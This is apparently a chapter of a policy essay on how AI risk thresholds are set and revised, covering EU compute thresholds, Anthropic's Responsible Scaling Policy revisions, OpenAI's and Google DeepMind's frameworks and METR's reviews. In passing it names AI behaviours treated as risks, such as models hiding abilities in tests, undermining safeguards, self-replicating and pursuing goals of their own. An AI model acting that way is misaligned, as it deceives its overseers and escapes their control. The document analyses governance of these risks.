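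Dickinson and Frazier argue that state laws written for a few extreme cases will also come to cover ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) supports them on the number of models, projecting around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. But California's $500 million revenue test limits its heavier duties to large companies, however many models cross the threshold, and New York has adopted the same figure.

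### Capability without training compute

A threshold can also miss models it should cover. The researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under the threshold, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a model it already has, or use more computation when people run the model.

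In January 2025, DeepSeek reported the results of applying reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards correct answers, to DeepSeek-V3. The experimental version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% of problems correct on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek later reported that this stage used about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the 2.8 million used for the base model. The total computing power used for both stages was still only about a third of the EU's threshold.

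When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose again, to 86.7%, without extra training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a dense model of Qwen's size uses about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning. Training Qwen took more than 50 million times as much. Adding the computation used to answer questions to the training total would therefore barely change it, unless a regulator counted all of a model's users together.

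Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the link further. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its reasoning model, to train a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The result scored 72.6% on AIME, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3%. By Epoch's estimate GPT-4o had taken 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, roughly 11 times as much as the Qwen model. (AIME tests one narrow skill, and GPT-4o knew far more about most other things.)

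The Commission's guidelines partly deal with distillation. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a developer must count the computation behind the original model as well as its own when deciding whether a distilled version is general-purpose. Applying the same method to the 10^25 FLOP threshold would still have left the distilled Qwen below it, because DeepSeek's and Alibaba's training together come to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that distils someone else's model also may not know how much computation the original took.

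Epoch's methods show how loose the connection between compute and capability has become. Where developers disclose nothing, its researchers estimate compute from test scores. When they tried this on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen2.5-72B's scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. They do not use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because these use so much computation while answering. They also think that the small versions of OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3-mini, are probably below the threshold.

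The amount of computation used to run AI models is growing quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of its AI chips had grown 2.6-fold. The amount of computation used to train a model does not indicate how many agents its owner will run at once, or for how long.

### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

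Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, made the main case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, that small models kept outperforming larger ones, and that techniques applied after the main training run could add a lot of capability for little compute. She concluded that any fixed threshold would soon be obsolete. If governments insisted on using compute, she preferred a threshold that was adjusted to the models released each year and combined with other measures of risk.

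Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, replied that she had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds. They argued that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models that may be dangerous and need closer examination, but should not use it alone to decide what safeguards a developer needs. Some false alarms are acceptable in a first filter, and compute suits the role because it is inexpensive to measure and available early.

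Hooker's predictions have held up better. The EU's threshold was out of date within about two years, and the techniques she pointed to proved very important. DeepSeek's model is a problem for even the modest version of the argument, because a first filter has to catch the most capable models, and this one rivalled OpenAI's best publicly available model on several tests. The Commission can still designate such a model individually, on criteria that include capabilities and number of users, but officials have to notice it first, which the filter was meant to make unnecessary. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

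Heim and Koessler are still right that nobody has found a better first filter. The industry paper in the German register favors capability tests, but acknowledges that models soon reach top marks on existing ones and that compute is the most appropriate quantitative measure for now. According to *Beyond Training*, even sympathetic researchers want capability tests and monitoring after release alongside the threshold. A moving threshold would keep the number of models above it from growing, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether their models would exceed it, and small, highly capable models would escape it even more easily.

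False alarms can also do harm. The same industry paper describes a small firm whose minor change to a model just under 10^25 FLOP pushes the total over the threshold. Such a firm might skip a safety improvement to avoid the duties that would follow. The paper's sponsors wanted lighter rules, but the incentive exists wherever a small step brings many more duties.

### Correcting a number

On paper, the EU's threshold is one of the easiest categories in the Act to correct. Under Article 51, as DATUREX reproduces it, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Officials do not have to compare the risks of different uses, as they do when changing Annex III.

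The problem is widely recognized. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary of the Digital Omnibus by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no change to the threshold, and the version of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10^25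 in September 2026.

By then the number had greater legal consequences. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

One likely reason for the delay is that a numerical threshold makes it obvious who would gain from changing it. The industry paper called for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch gives a numerical estimate for 25 of the 33 models it lists, and only two of those, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, are above that level. The other 23 would fall below it, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and two models from the French company Mistral. Officials who made the change would have to explain why the law no longer presumed those models to be a systemic risk.

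People who agree that the number is out of date can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. If the category is meant for the most advanced models of the day, as the Commission says, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If it is meant for models that can do a particular kind of harm, the threshold should fall, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If training methods became three times as efficient each year (an illustrative figure), an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2023 does not become harmless because better models exist, though governments may have improved their defences since then.

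So a number makes an error much easier to detect, but it has not yet made this one quick to correct. The verbal definition of "safety component" was also slow to change. appliedAI documented the confusion over that term in March 2023, and legislators amended the definition in July 2026 because a deadline forced them to reopen the Act. No similar deadline applies to the threshold. The tenfold change in the Commission's guidelines came shortly before the duties for general-purpose models began.

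The wording behind the compute threshold has held up better than the threshold. "High impact capabilities" refers to whatever the most advanced models can do at the time, so the Commission can exempt an unremarkable model above the threshold, or designate a dangerous one below it, without amending the rules. But it would have to decide case by case, which becomes less practical as the number of cases grows.

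A category like recruitment has no equivalent of Epoch's list. Epoch's researchers could use published papers, test scores and guesses about chips to show that the threshold was out of date. Checking the recruitment entry in the same way would require records of how recruiters use the rankings.

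## How AI companies have revised their own risk thresholds

Governments measure the computation used to train a model because they cannot easily test what the model can do. Companies can more easily test the models they build, and several have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that commit them to stricter safeguards once a model's abilities reach a set level, called a capability threshold.

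A company can rewrite its framework without the agreement of a legislature or agency. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows the company to publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. California and some other governments now require large developers to publish frameworks but let them choose the thresholds.

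AI companies face few obstacles to revising their risk thresholds, so they can do it quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. By comparison, the FDA took 20 to 37 months for each of its best-known reclassifications.

Revising thresholds quickly is useful only if the changes are good. A revision can correct a threshold that evidence has shown to be wrong, or state the same threshold more precisely. It can also weaken the policy by requiring less of the company without evidence that the danger is smaller. Companies seldom say that a change weakens their policy, so finding such changes requires comparing the old and new texts.

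### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic built version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time. ASL-3 covered models that could, for example, help people make weapons capable of mass killing, and called for stricter protection against misuse and theft.

In announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) recalls that it had specified the nearer levels, ASL-2 and ASL-3, in detail and deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. It also committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it was building models at the level below.

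Anthropic's AI Safety Level (ASL) scale described each model with one number, on the assumption that dangerous abilities would arrive together. But a model might be highly capable in virology and still program poorly. In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, Anthropic stopped using ASLs to classify models and used them only for sets of safeguards. Each dangerous ability got its own threshold, and reaching it triggered safeguards for that ability. In March 2025 the company also dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

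The first of these changes was a harder kind of correction because Anthropic had divided its categories in the wrong way, and it took the company 13 months. The second followed logically from the first, but it also removed a deadline without replacing it with anything equally firm.

### What a year of testing changed

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to spread to other computers and keep itself running without human help. In version 2.0, Anthropic demoted this to a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its preparations, but would not automatically add safeguards. Anthropic explained in the changelog that it had wanted "to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities, at the level it first chose, called for ASL-3.

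This was also a correction, if Anthropic's judgement was sound. The company was unusually frank that it had codified a placeholder threshold early, concluded that it was too strict and changed it. A legislature that had put the same threshold in a statute might still be defending it.

Under the first policy, the board approved particular tests in advance. Version 2.0 also replaced this approach with a requirement that Anthropic argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said it made the change because tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

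In Kaplow's terms, Anthropic replaced a rule with a standard. That suits a small number of models that differ from one another, but it makes the policy harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can ask whether a company ran a named test and what the model scored, but it is a matter of opinion whether an overall case is convincing, and the company giving that opinion wants to release the model.

Anthropic limited this problem with a strict default. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. American law has a similar default for new medical devices.

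Some other changes in version 2.0 are harder to defend. In its update notes, Anthropic (2026) admits several lapses under the first policy. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In one area, it had not designed the tests to show the required safety margin for a model scaled up sixfold. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do.

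Anthropic then extended the interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. It said that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. Both reasons are believable, but they concern how hard the rules were to follow, not whether the danger was smaller than Anthropic had thought. The longer interval slightly weakened the rules.

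In May 2025, Anthropic made a small edit to its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had never covered highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by an employee. The argument is coherent, but Anthropic made it in the same month that it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards to a model.

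### The zone of ambiguity

The biological threshold is the best test of whether a company can tell when a model has crossed one of the company's thresholds. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use biological weapons.

Anthropic found that its models had begun to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing a test of knowledge does not show that a novice could produce a weapon, so the company could not show that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long trial in a real laboratory to settle the question, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

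Faster trials would solve only part of this. In a made-up example, 8% of novices complete a laboratory task without a model and 12% complete it with one. Even if the trial were large enough to make that difference certain, people would still disagree about whether the help was "significant", because the threshold contains no number. The EU's compute threshold is easier to apply but is a poor measure of danger.

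In May 2025 Anthropic followed its default and applied ASL-3 safeguards without having established that a model needed them. The threshold worked as an internal trigger but was much less useful for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could show governments and competitors its evidence and ask them to act, but its uncertainty made for what it called "a weak external case".

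Anthropic has since rewritten its threshold for more advanced weapons. In 2025, the test was whether a model could "substantially uplift" the programmes of moderately resourced states. It is now whether a model can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whose scarcity holds such programmes back. The new test is clearer, but it carries a lighter duty. In 2025, Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had yet to specify. It now plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of request.

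Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its current ones name only chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 the company also listed hacking as an ability to watch, without setting a threshold for it. Version 3.4 of the policy still has no hacking threshold, although Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April 2026. The separate documents in which Anthropic handles its legal obligations may cover some of these risks.

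### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would have to pause if a model was about to cross a threshold and the safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors were doing.

Version 3.0 ended that commitment. The policy now has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and another of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says of the measures on the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

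Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The zone of ambiguity had weakened the public case for acting, American politics had turned against regulation, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its old promise by defining ASL-4 so that it was easy to reach. It said that this would have undermined the policy's intent, which is true, and other companies might have been less open about the change.

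Anthropic also abandoned fixed lists of safeguards for future models, correcting an approach it had found "overly rigid". It said a developer should instead make a "strong argument" that a model will not lead to a catastrophe, by whatever means work at the time. The company had tried writing detailed lists in 2023, loosened the ASL-3 list in 2024 because the details went out of date, and never managed to write one for ASL-4.

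The end of the pause commitment was a weakening. Anthropic mainly argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. But Anthropic writes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It revised its commitment based on a prediction, much as Colorado's legislators did when they rewrote a law that had never applied to anyone. The prediction may be right, but when Anthropic changed the replication threshold, it had at least worked with the old one for a year.

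Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety case. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will contain it as well as they do, delaying development if necessary. Neither condition is likely to hold often, because OpenAI and Google are too close for Anthropic to be sure of a long lead, and a company rarely has strong evidence about all its rivals' safeguards.

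Version 3.1, of April 2026, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which nobody had doubted. But after the February change, outsiders could no longer say the company had broken its word if it did not pause.

Some of the changes added requirements. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Since April 2026 its trustees have been able to demand an outside review of a report, and since July the company has had to disclose where it has redacted one. But the July version also reduced the number of staff who must see the full text, from everyone with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people.

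### One threshold, rewritten repeatedly

Of its risk thresholds, Anthropic has had the most trouble with the one for AI that speeds up AI research. If models can do most of the work of improving models, each generation could arrive faster than the last, and the dangers covered by the other thresholds could arrive sooner too.

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" |
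| 2.1 and 2.2, 2025 | Lower level: doing all the work of "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher"; higher level: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, but explicitly of progress in AI's overall capabilities |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation and likely to accelerate further; or models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost |

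Anthropic dropped its lower 2025 threshold when its models were already close to reaching it. On 10 February 2026 the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold with a much harder one to reach.

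The change weakened the policy on paper, but probably only slightly in practice. Crossing the lower level would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that the model was not pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic already had ASL-3 safeguards in place, and it had promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for each more capable model. The current policy also has a separate threshold for untrustworthy AI in high-stakes settings, which covers much the same concern.

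The April 2026 change clarified what had to double. Some readers thought version 3.0 might mean the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1 specified the pace of progress. The two differ greatly, as an example in the policy helps to show. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one, which is a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before.

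Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that, because they also need computing power for experiments, which AI does not supply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumed that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Her range of two to three times for algorithms gives four to nine times for labour. A reader who took version 3.0 to mean productivity would have put the threshold at two times.

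Anthropic called this a clarification, which seems fair, since the original wording did refer to progress. But a careful reader could have placed the threshold at either two or nine, so that wording had not fixed very much.

The July revision went further by excluding cases in which AI makes research dramatically faster but overall progress stays level or slows. Suppose good ideas became so hard to find that progress would have halved without AI, and AI restored it to its old pace. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress relative to a world without it. Under version 3.4 this does not count, because the threshold is meant to identify the start of a process that feeds on itself. The change clarifies the category and also narrows it. Anthropic presented it as a way of capturing what it had always meant, and said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

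### A line at two and an estimate of 1.97

The cut-off date for models covered by Anthropic's next risk report was 15 July, a week after that revision. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new versions of both the research threshold and the one for advanced biological weapons. Anyone comparing it with the February report would therefore be comparing models assessed against different thresholds.

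The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Had the factor been 2% higher, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR had been more critical of the February edition, saying in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

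METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work by October. Progress over the previous 12 months had been about twice as fast as in the 12 months before, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the confidential material. She concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. Anthropic said that publishing the evidence could speed up other developers. That is a real concern if the danger is faster AI research, but the redactions also leave the public relying on the company and one reviewer.

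Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it had to describe its risks to investors. On 2 November it told them that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. According to the document describing Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that model had probably not met the threshold by itself.

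Counting expectations makes the category stricter in one way, because it means Anthropic's policy allows the company to act on a forecast. Signs of faster progress appear only after the research that caused them, so a company that waited for proof would always be late, which is a small-scale version of the evidence dilemma.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have become lighter, though. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security at the higher research level, enough to stop states from stealing the model. Version 3.4 only recommends comparable security to the industry. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all its important AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings. This is serious work, but the company can do it while it continues to train models.

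Even the requirement for outside review is uncertain. Anthropic must get a review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company has concluded crosses the research threshold. In November it concluded that it had met the threshold as a company, based on models it had not yet built. Read literally, the requirement therefore does not apply to any existing model. Anthropic may well commission a review anyway, as it did with METR.

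### OpenAI drops persuasion and reaches "Critical"

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, marked as a beta version, in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Dangers with thresholds | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Hacking; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
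| Dangers under study, without thresholds | None listed by name | Long-range autonomy, hiding abilities in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Condition for release | Risk no higher than medium after safeguards | For a model at the high level, safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |

OpenAI's decision to drop the two lower risk levels was mostly a clarification. Under the first version of its framework, OpenAI could release a highly capable model if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to medium. Under the second, it can release one if the safeguards are good enough. The two tests are nearly the same, although the first at least required OpenAI to score the remaining risk.

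OpenAI's new research categories resemble Anthropic's checkpoint. OpenAI stopped attaching fixed duties to abilities such as self-replication and committed to studying them instead. It now sets thresholds only for harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Publishing these five conditions was an improvement, because outsiders can use them to argue about whether a category belongs on the list. It is less clear that moving abilities into the research categories corrected a mistake, since OpenAI had little evidence that those abilities were harmless.

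The clearest weakening is in OpenAI's treatment of persuasion, the one category in which it had rated GPT-4o above low in 2024. The company said it would deal with persuasion through other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. Rules on use can work against customers the company can see, but they protect less well if the model itself becomes far more persuasive than people, because no threshold requires OpenAI to check for that before release.

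The 2025 version also let OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly. Anthropic made a similar argument about competitors ten months later, in 2026, but rebuilt its whole policy around it, while OpenAI had included it as an exception to its rules.

In August 2026 OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the decision to a forthcoming model, Astra, which was approaching the "Critical" level for hacking. The news followed a breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The safeguards were also becoming more demanding to run, with new monitoring that used about 20% more computing power.

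It was also unclear who was applying the existing thresholds. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. It matters because a threshold that rests on judgement depends on the people who make the judgement, and a company can replace them without changing the threshold's wording.

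On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made the decision under its April 2025 framework, two weeks after the news that it would replace that framework, although it could have waited for a new one with a higher threshold.

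OpenAI's 2025 framework had left the safeguards for Critical models unspecified, much as Anthropic had done with ASL-4. It required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards, so OpenAI had to define them when a model reached that level. Leaving a distant level undefined avoids guessing about technology that does not exist yet, but it means the company sets the requirements when it has a finished model waiting and the strongest reason to keep them modest.

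OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version by early December. The rewrite has taken more than three months, although a company can change its framework in a day. Until the new version appears, it is unclear whether it will correct or weaken the thresholds.

### Google DeepMind adds a category

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets "critical capability levels", which work much like the other companies' thresholds. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

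Google DeepMind created its category for mass persuasion five months after OpenAI removed a similar one, and the evidence is unlikely to have changed much in between. The companies seem to disagree about what a threshold is for. OpenAI reserves thresholds for harm that is sudden or irreversible, and mass persuasion would probably work slowly enough for a company to notice and respond. The argument for including it is that slow harm can also be hard to undo. By the time anyone could measure a shift in what millions of people believe, it might already have changed an election or a law.

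When Google DeepMind added manipulation as a risk category, it either corrected an omission or, if manipulation is not a real danger, took on some extra testing. Missing a real danger would be worse than running unnecessary tests, so this favours including the category, at least while it requires little more than testing.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind also added earlier-warning levels below the critical ones. A model that reaches one is not yet dangerous enough to need the full safeguards, but the company then knows that later models might be. These levels address a weakness that all three frameworks share. With only one threshold, a company may not learn that it needs a safeguard until the model is ready and the safeguard is still a year away. Anthropic's policy says that earlier or more measurable thresholds "may be sensible" for AI research, but the company has not adopted any in that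 area.

Earlier-warning levels correct a framework by making it stricter, and they add little burden. They would also have let Anthropic say something more definite about biological risk, where it knew its models were approaching the threshold but could not tell whether they had crossed it.

### Revising a threshold as a model approaches it

In several cases, companies weakened their rules just as a threshold was about to affect them. Anthropic doubled its testing interval after missing a deadline. It narrowed its security standard in the month the standard first applied, and it replaced the lower research threshold two weeks after saying it could barely rule out having crossed that threshold. OpenAI began rewriting its framework as Astra approached the highest level.

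When a company changes a risk threshold as its models approach it, the timing alone does not show whether the company learned something or found the threshold inconvenient. Companies discover a threshold's flaws only when they have to apply it. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 that quick tests of biological knowledge would prove inconclusive, because no model could pass them at the time. A company that was learning honestly would therefore also make most of its changes when its models came close to a threshold.

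The direction of the changes is more informative. Companies that are learning honestly should sometimes find that a threshold was too lax. Google DeepMind's additions and Anthropic's 2024 decision to add a threshold for AI research both fit that description. But when a company revised a threshold that one of its own models was about to reach, it nearly always weakened the requirements or kept them the same in vaguer terms. There are too few cases for this pattern to be more than suggestive.

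Some of this record fits a prediction Zvi Mowshowitz made in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to treat an obviously risky model as though it had crossed, even if it technically stays below the threshold. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count.

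Events in autumn 2026 reflected better on the companies than his first prediction had. OpenAI put Astra in its highest category without changing the definition, and Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold when it could have kept arguing about the 1.97 figure. Both decisions had a downside, since the companies had investors to reassure. But neither company had to stop training models as a result, which made it easier to admit crossing a threshold.

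### The dispute over Anthropic's dropped promise

Holden Karnofsky promoted conditional commitments of this kind before he joined Anthropic. In 2024, he wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that they included a promise to delay development if the safeguards were not ready in time. In 2026, he defended the rewrite that removed that promise. He argued that one company stopping alone would do little for safety, and that companies should be free to admit that a commitment was badly designed and replace it.

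The second claim is a good argument for revisable categories in general. If people punish every change as a betrayal, companies will make only vague promises, or will keep bad ones and quietly reinterpret them so that they no longer apply. A strict pause rule could also distort testing. When finding that a model has crossed a threshold would cost billions of dollars, testers come under pressure to find that it has not.

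The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) raised concerns about the rewrite. The main problem is credibility. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that happened. Competitors, customers and governments that had relied on the promise now know that the next version can change just as easily. The new standard of a "strong argument" adds to the problem, because the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic recognises this, and its policy says that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge such arguments for all the leading developers.

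Public criticism grew sharply in November. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and says that it "has quietly weakened its safety pledges". The nonprofit Center for AI Safety led the effort and announced it on 18 November in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Anthropic's shares went on sale the next day in the largest such offering on record, raising more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for arguing that AI should develop faster.

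"Weakened" is accurate, but "quietly" does not fairly describe version 3.0, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation of what had gone wrong. "Quietly" better describes how the company narrowed its security standard in 2025, by amending a footnote. Because the signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is, the statement is better evidence that Anthropic's reputation has suffered than that any particular threshold is set at the wrong level.

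Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered part of the criticism on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that halting AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" but that the industry must slow down enough to get through the present stage safely. He asks for legislation that would include risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the companies and "speed limits" on self-improving AI. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument from February, because a company that will not bind itself alone can still ask for a law that binds everyone, although it gives up nothing until the law passes.

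On the same day, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nine months earlier, the company had removed the commitment that might have required such a pause, so the pause supports its claim that it did not need the rule in order to act. But a pause in general release does not by itself stop Anthropic from training new models or using them in its own research, and the research threshold is mainly about what happens inside the company.

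The pause is not part of the policy either. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, the current text was still version 3.4, from July. The company can therefore resume releases at any time without revising the policy.

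## Why wrong categories persist, and how laws can be built to correct them

An AI company can rewrite a capability threshold in a day, partly because few outsiders depend on it. Once a legal category applies, sellers, certifiers, tax authorities and researchers arrange their work around it, and many of them lose something when it changes. A correct category should be hard to change, but most of what keeps a category in place works equally well whether it is right or wrong.

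### Exemptions, references and money already spent

Legislators often exempt products already on sale, because their makers would otherwise fight the law. Some American medical devices kept such an exemption for decades, and the AI Act exempts most high-risk systems sold before December 2027 until their design changes significantly. These exemptions help bad categories survive, because the established sellers who know whether the duties make sense have less reason to complain about duties they don't have to meet. The newcomers that must meet them are usually smaller, and some give up before they have any experience to report.

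This effect fades as old products leave the market. If sellers replace 20% of the exempt products each year, about a third remain after five years. If they replace 5%, more than three-quarters remain. Sellers normally replace software quickly, but less quickly when a redesign would end its exemption.

A second cause of lock-in is that other laws come to refer to the category. American drug law sorts drugs into five "schedules", and cannabis has been in the strictest, Schedule I, since 1970. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026), a tax rule denies certain deductions to any business that sells drugs in Schedules I or II. Suppose a cannabis shop has sales of $1 million, pays $600,000 for its stock and spends $300,000 on rent and wages. An ordinary company with the same $100,000 profit would owe $21,000 in federal tax.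 The cannabis shop can deduct the cost of its stock but not its rent and wages, so it is taxed on $400,000 and owes $84,000. A decision about the drug's medical value therefore also affects $63,000 a year of this shop's tax, which gives people with no opinion on medicine a reason to join the argument.

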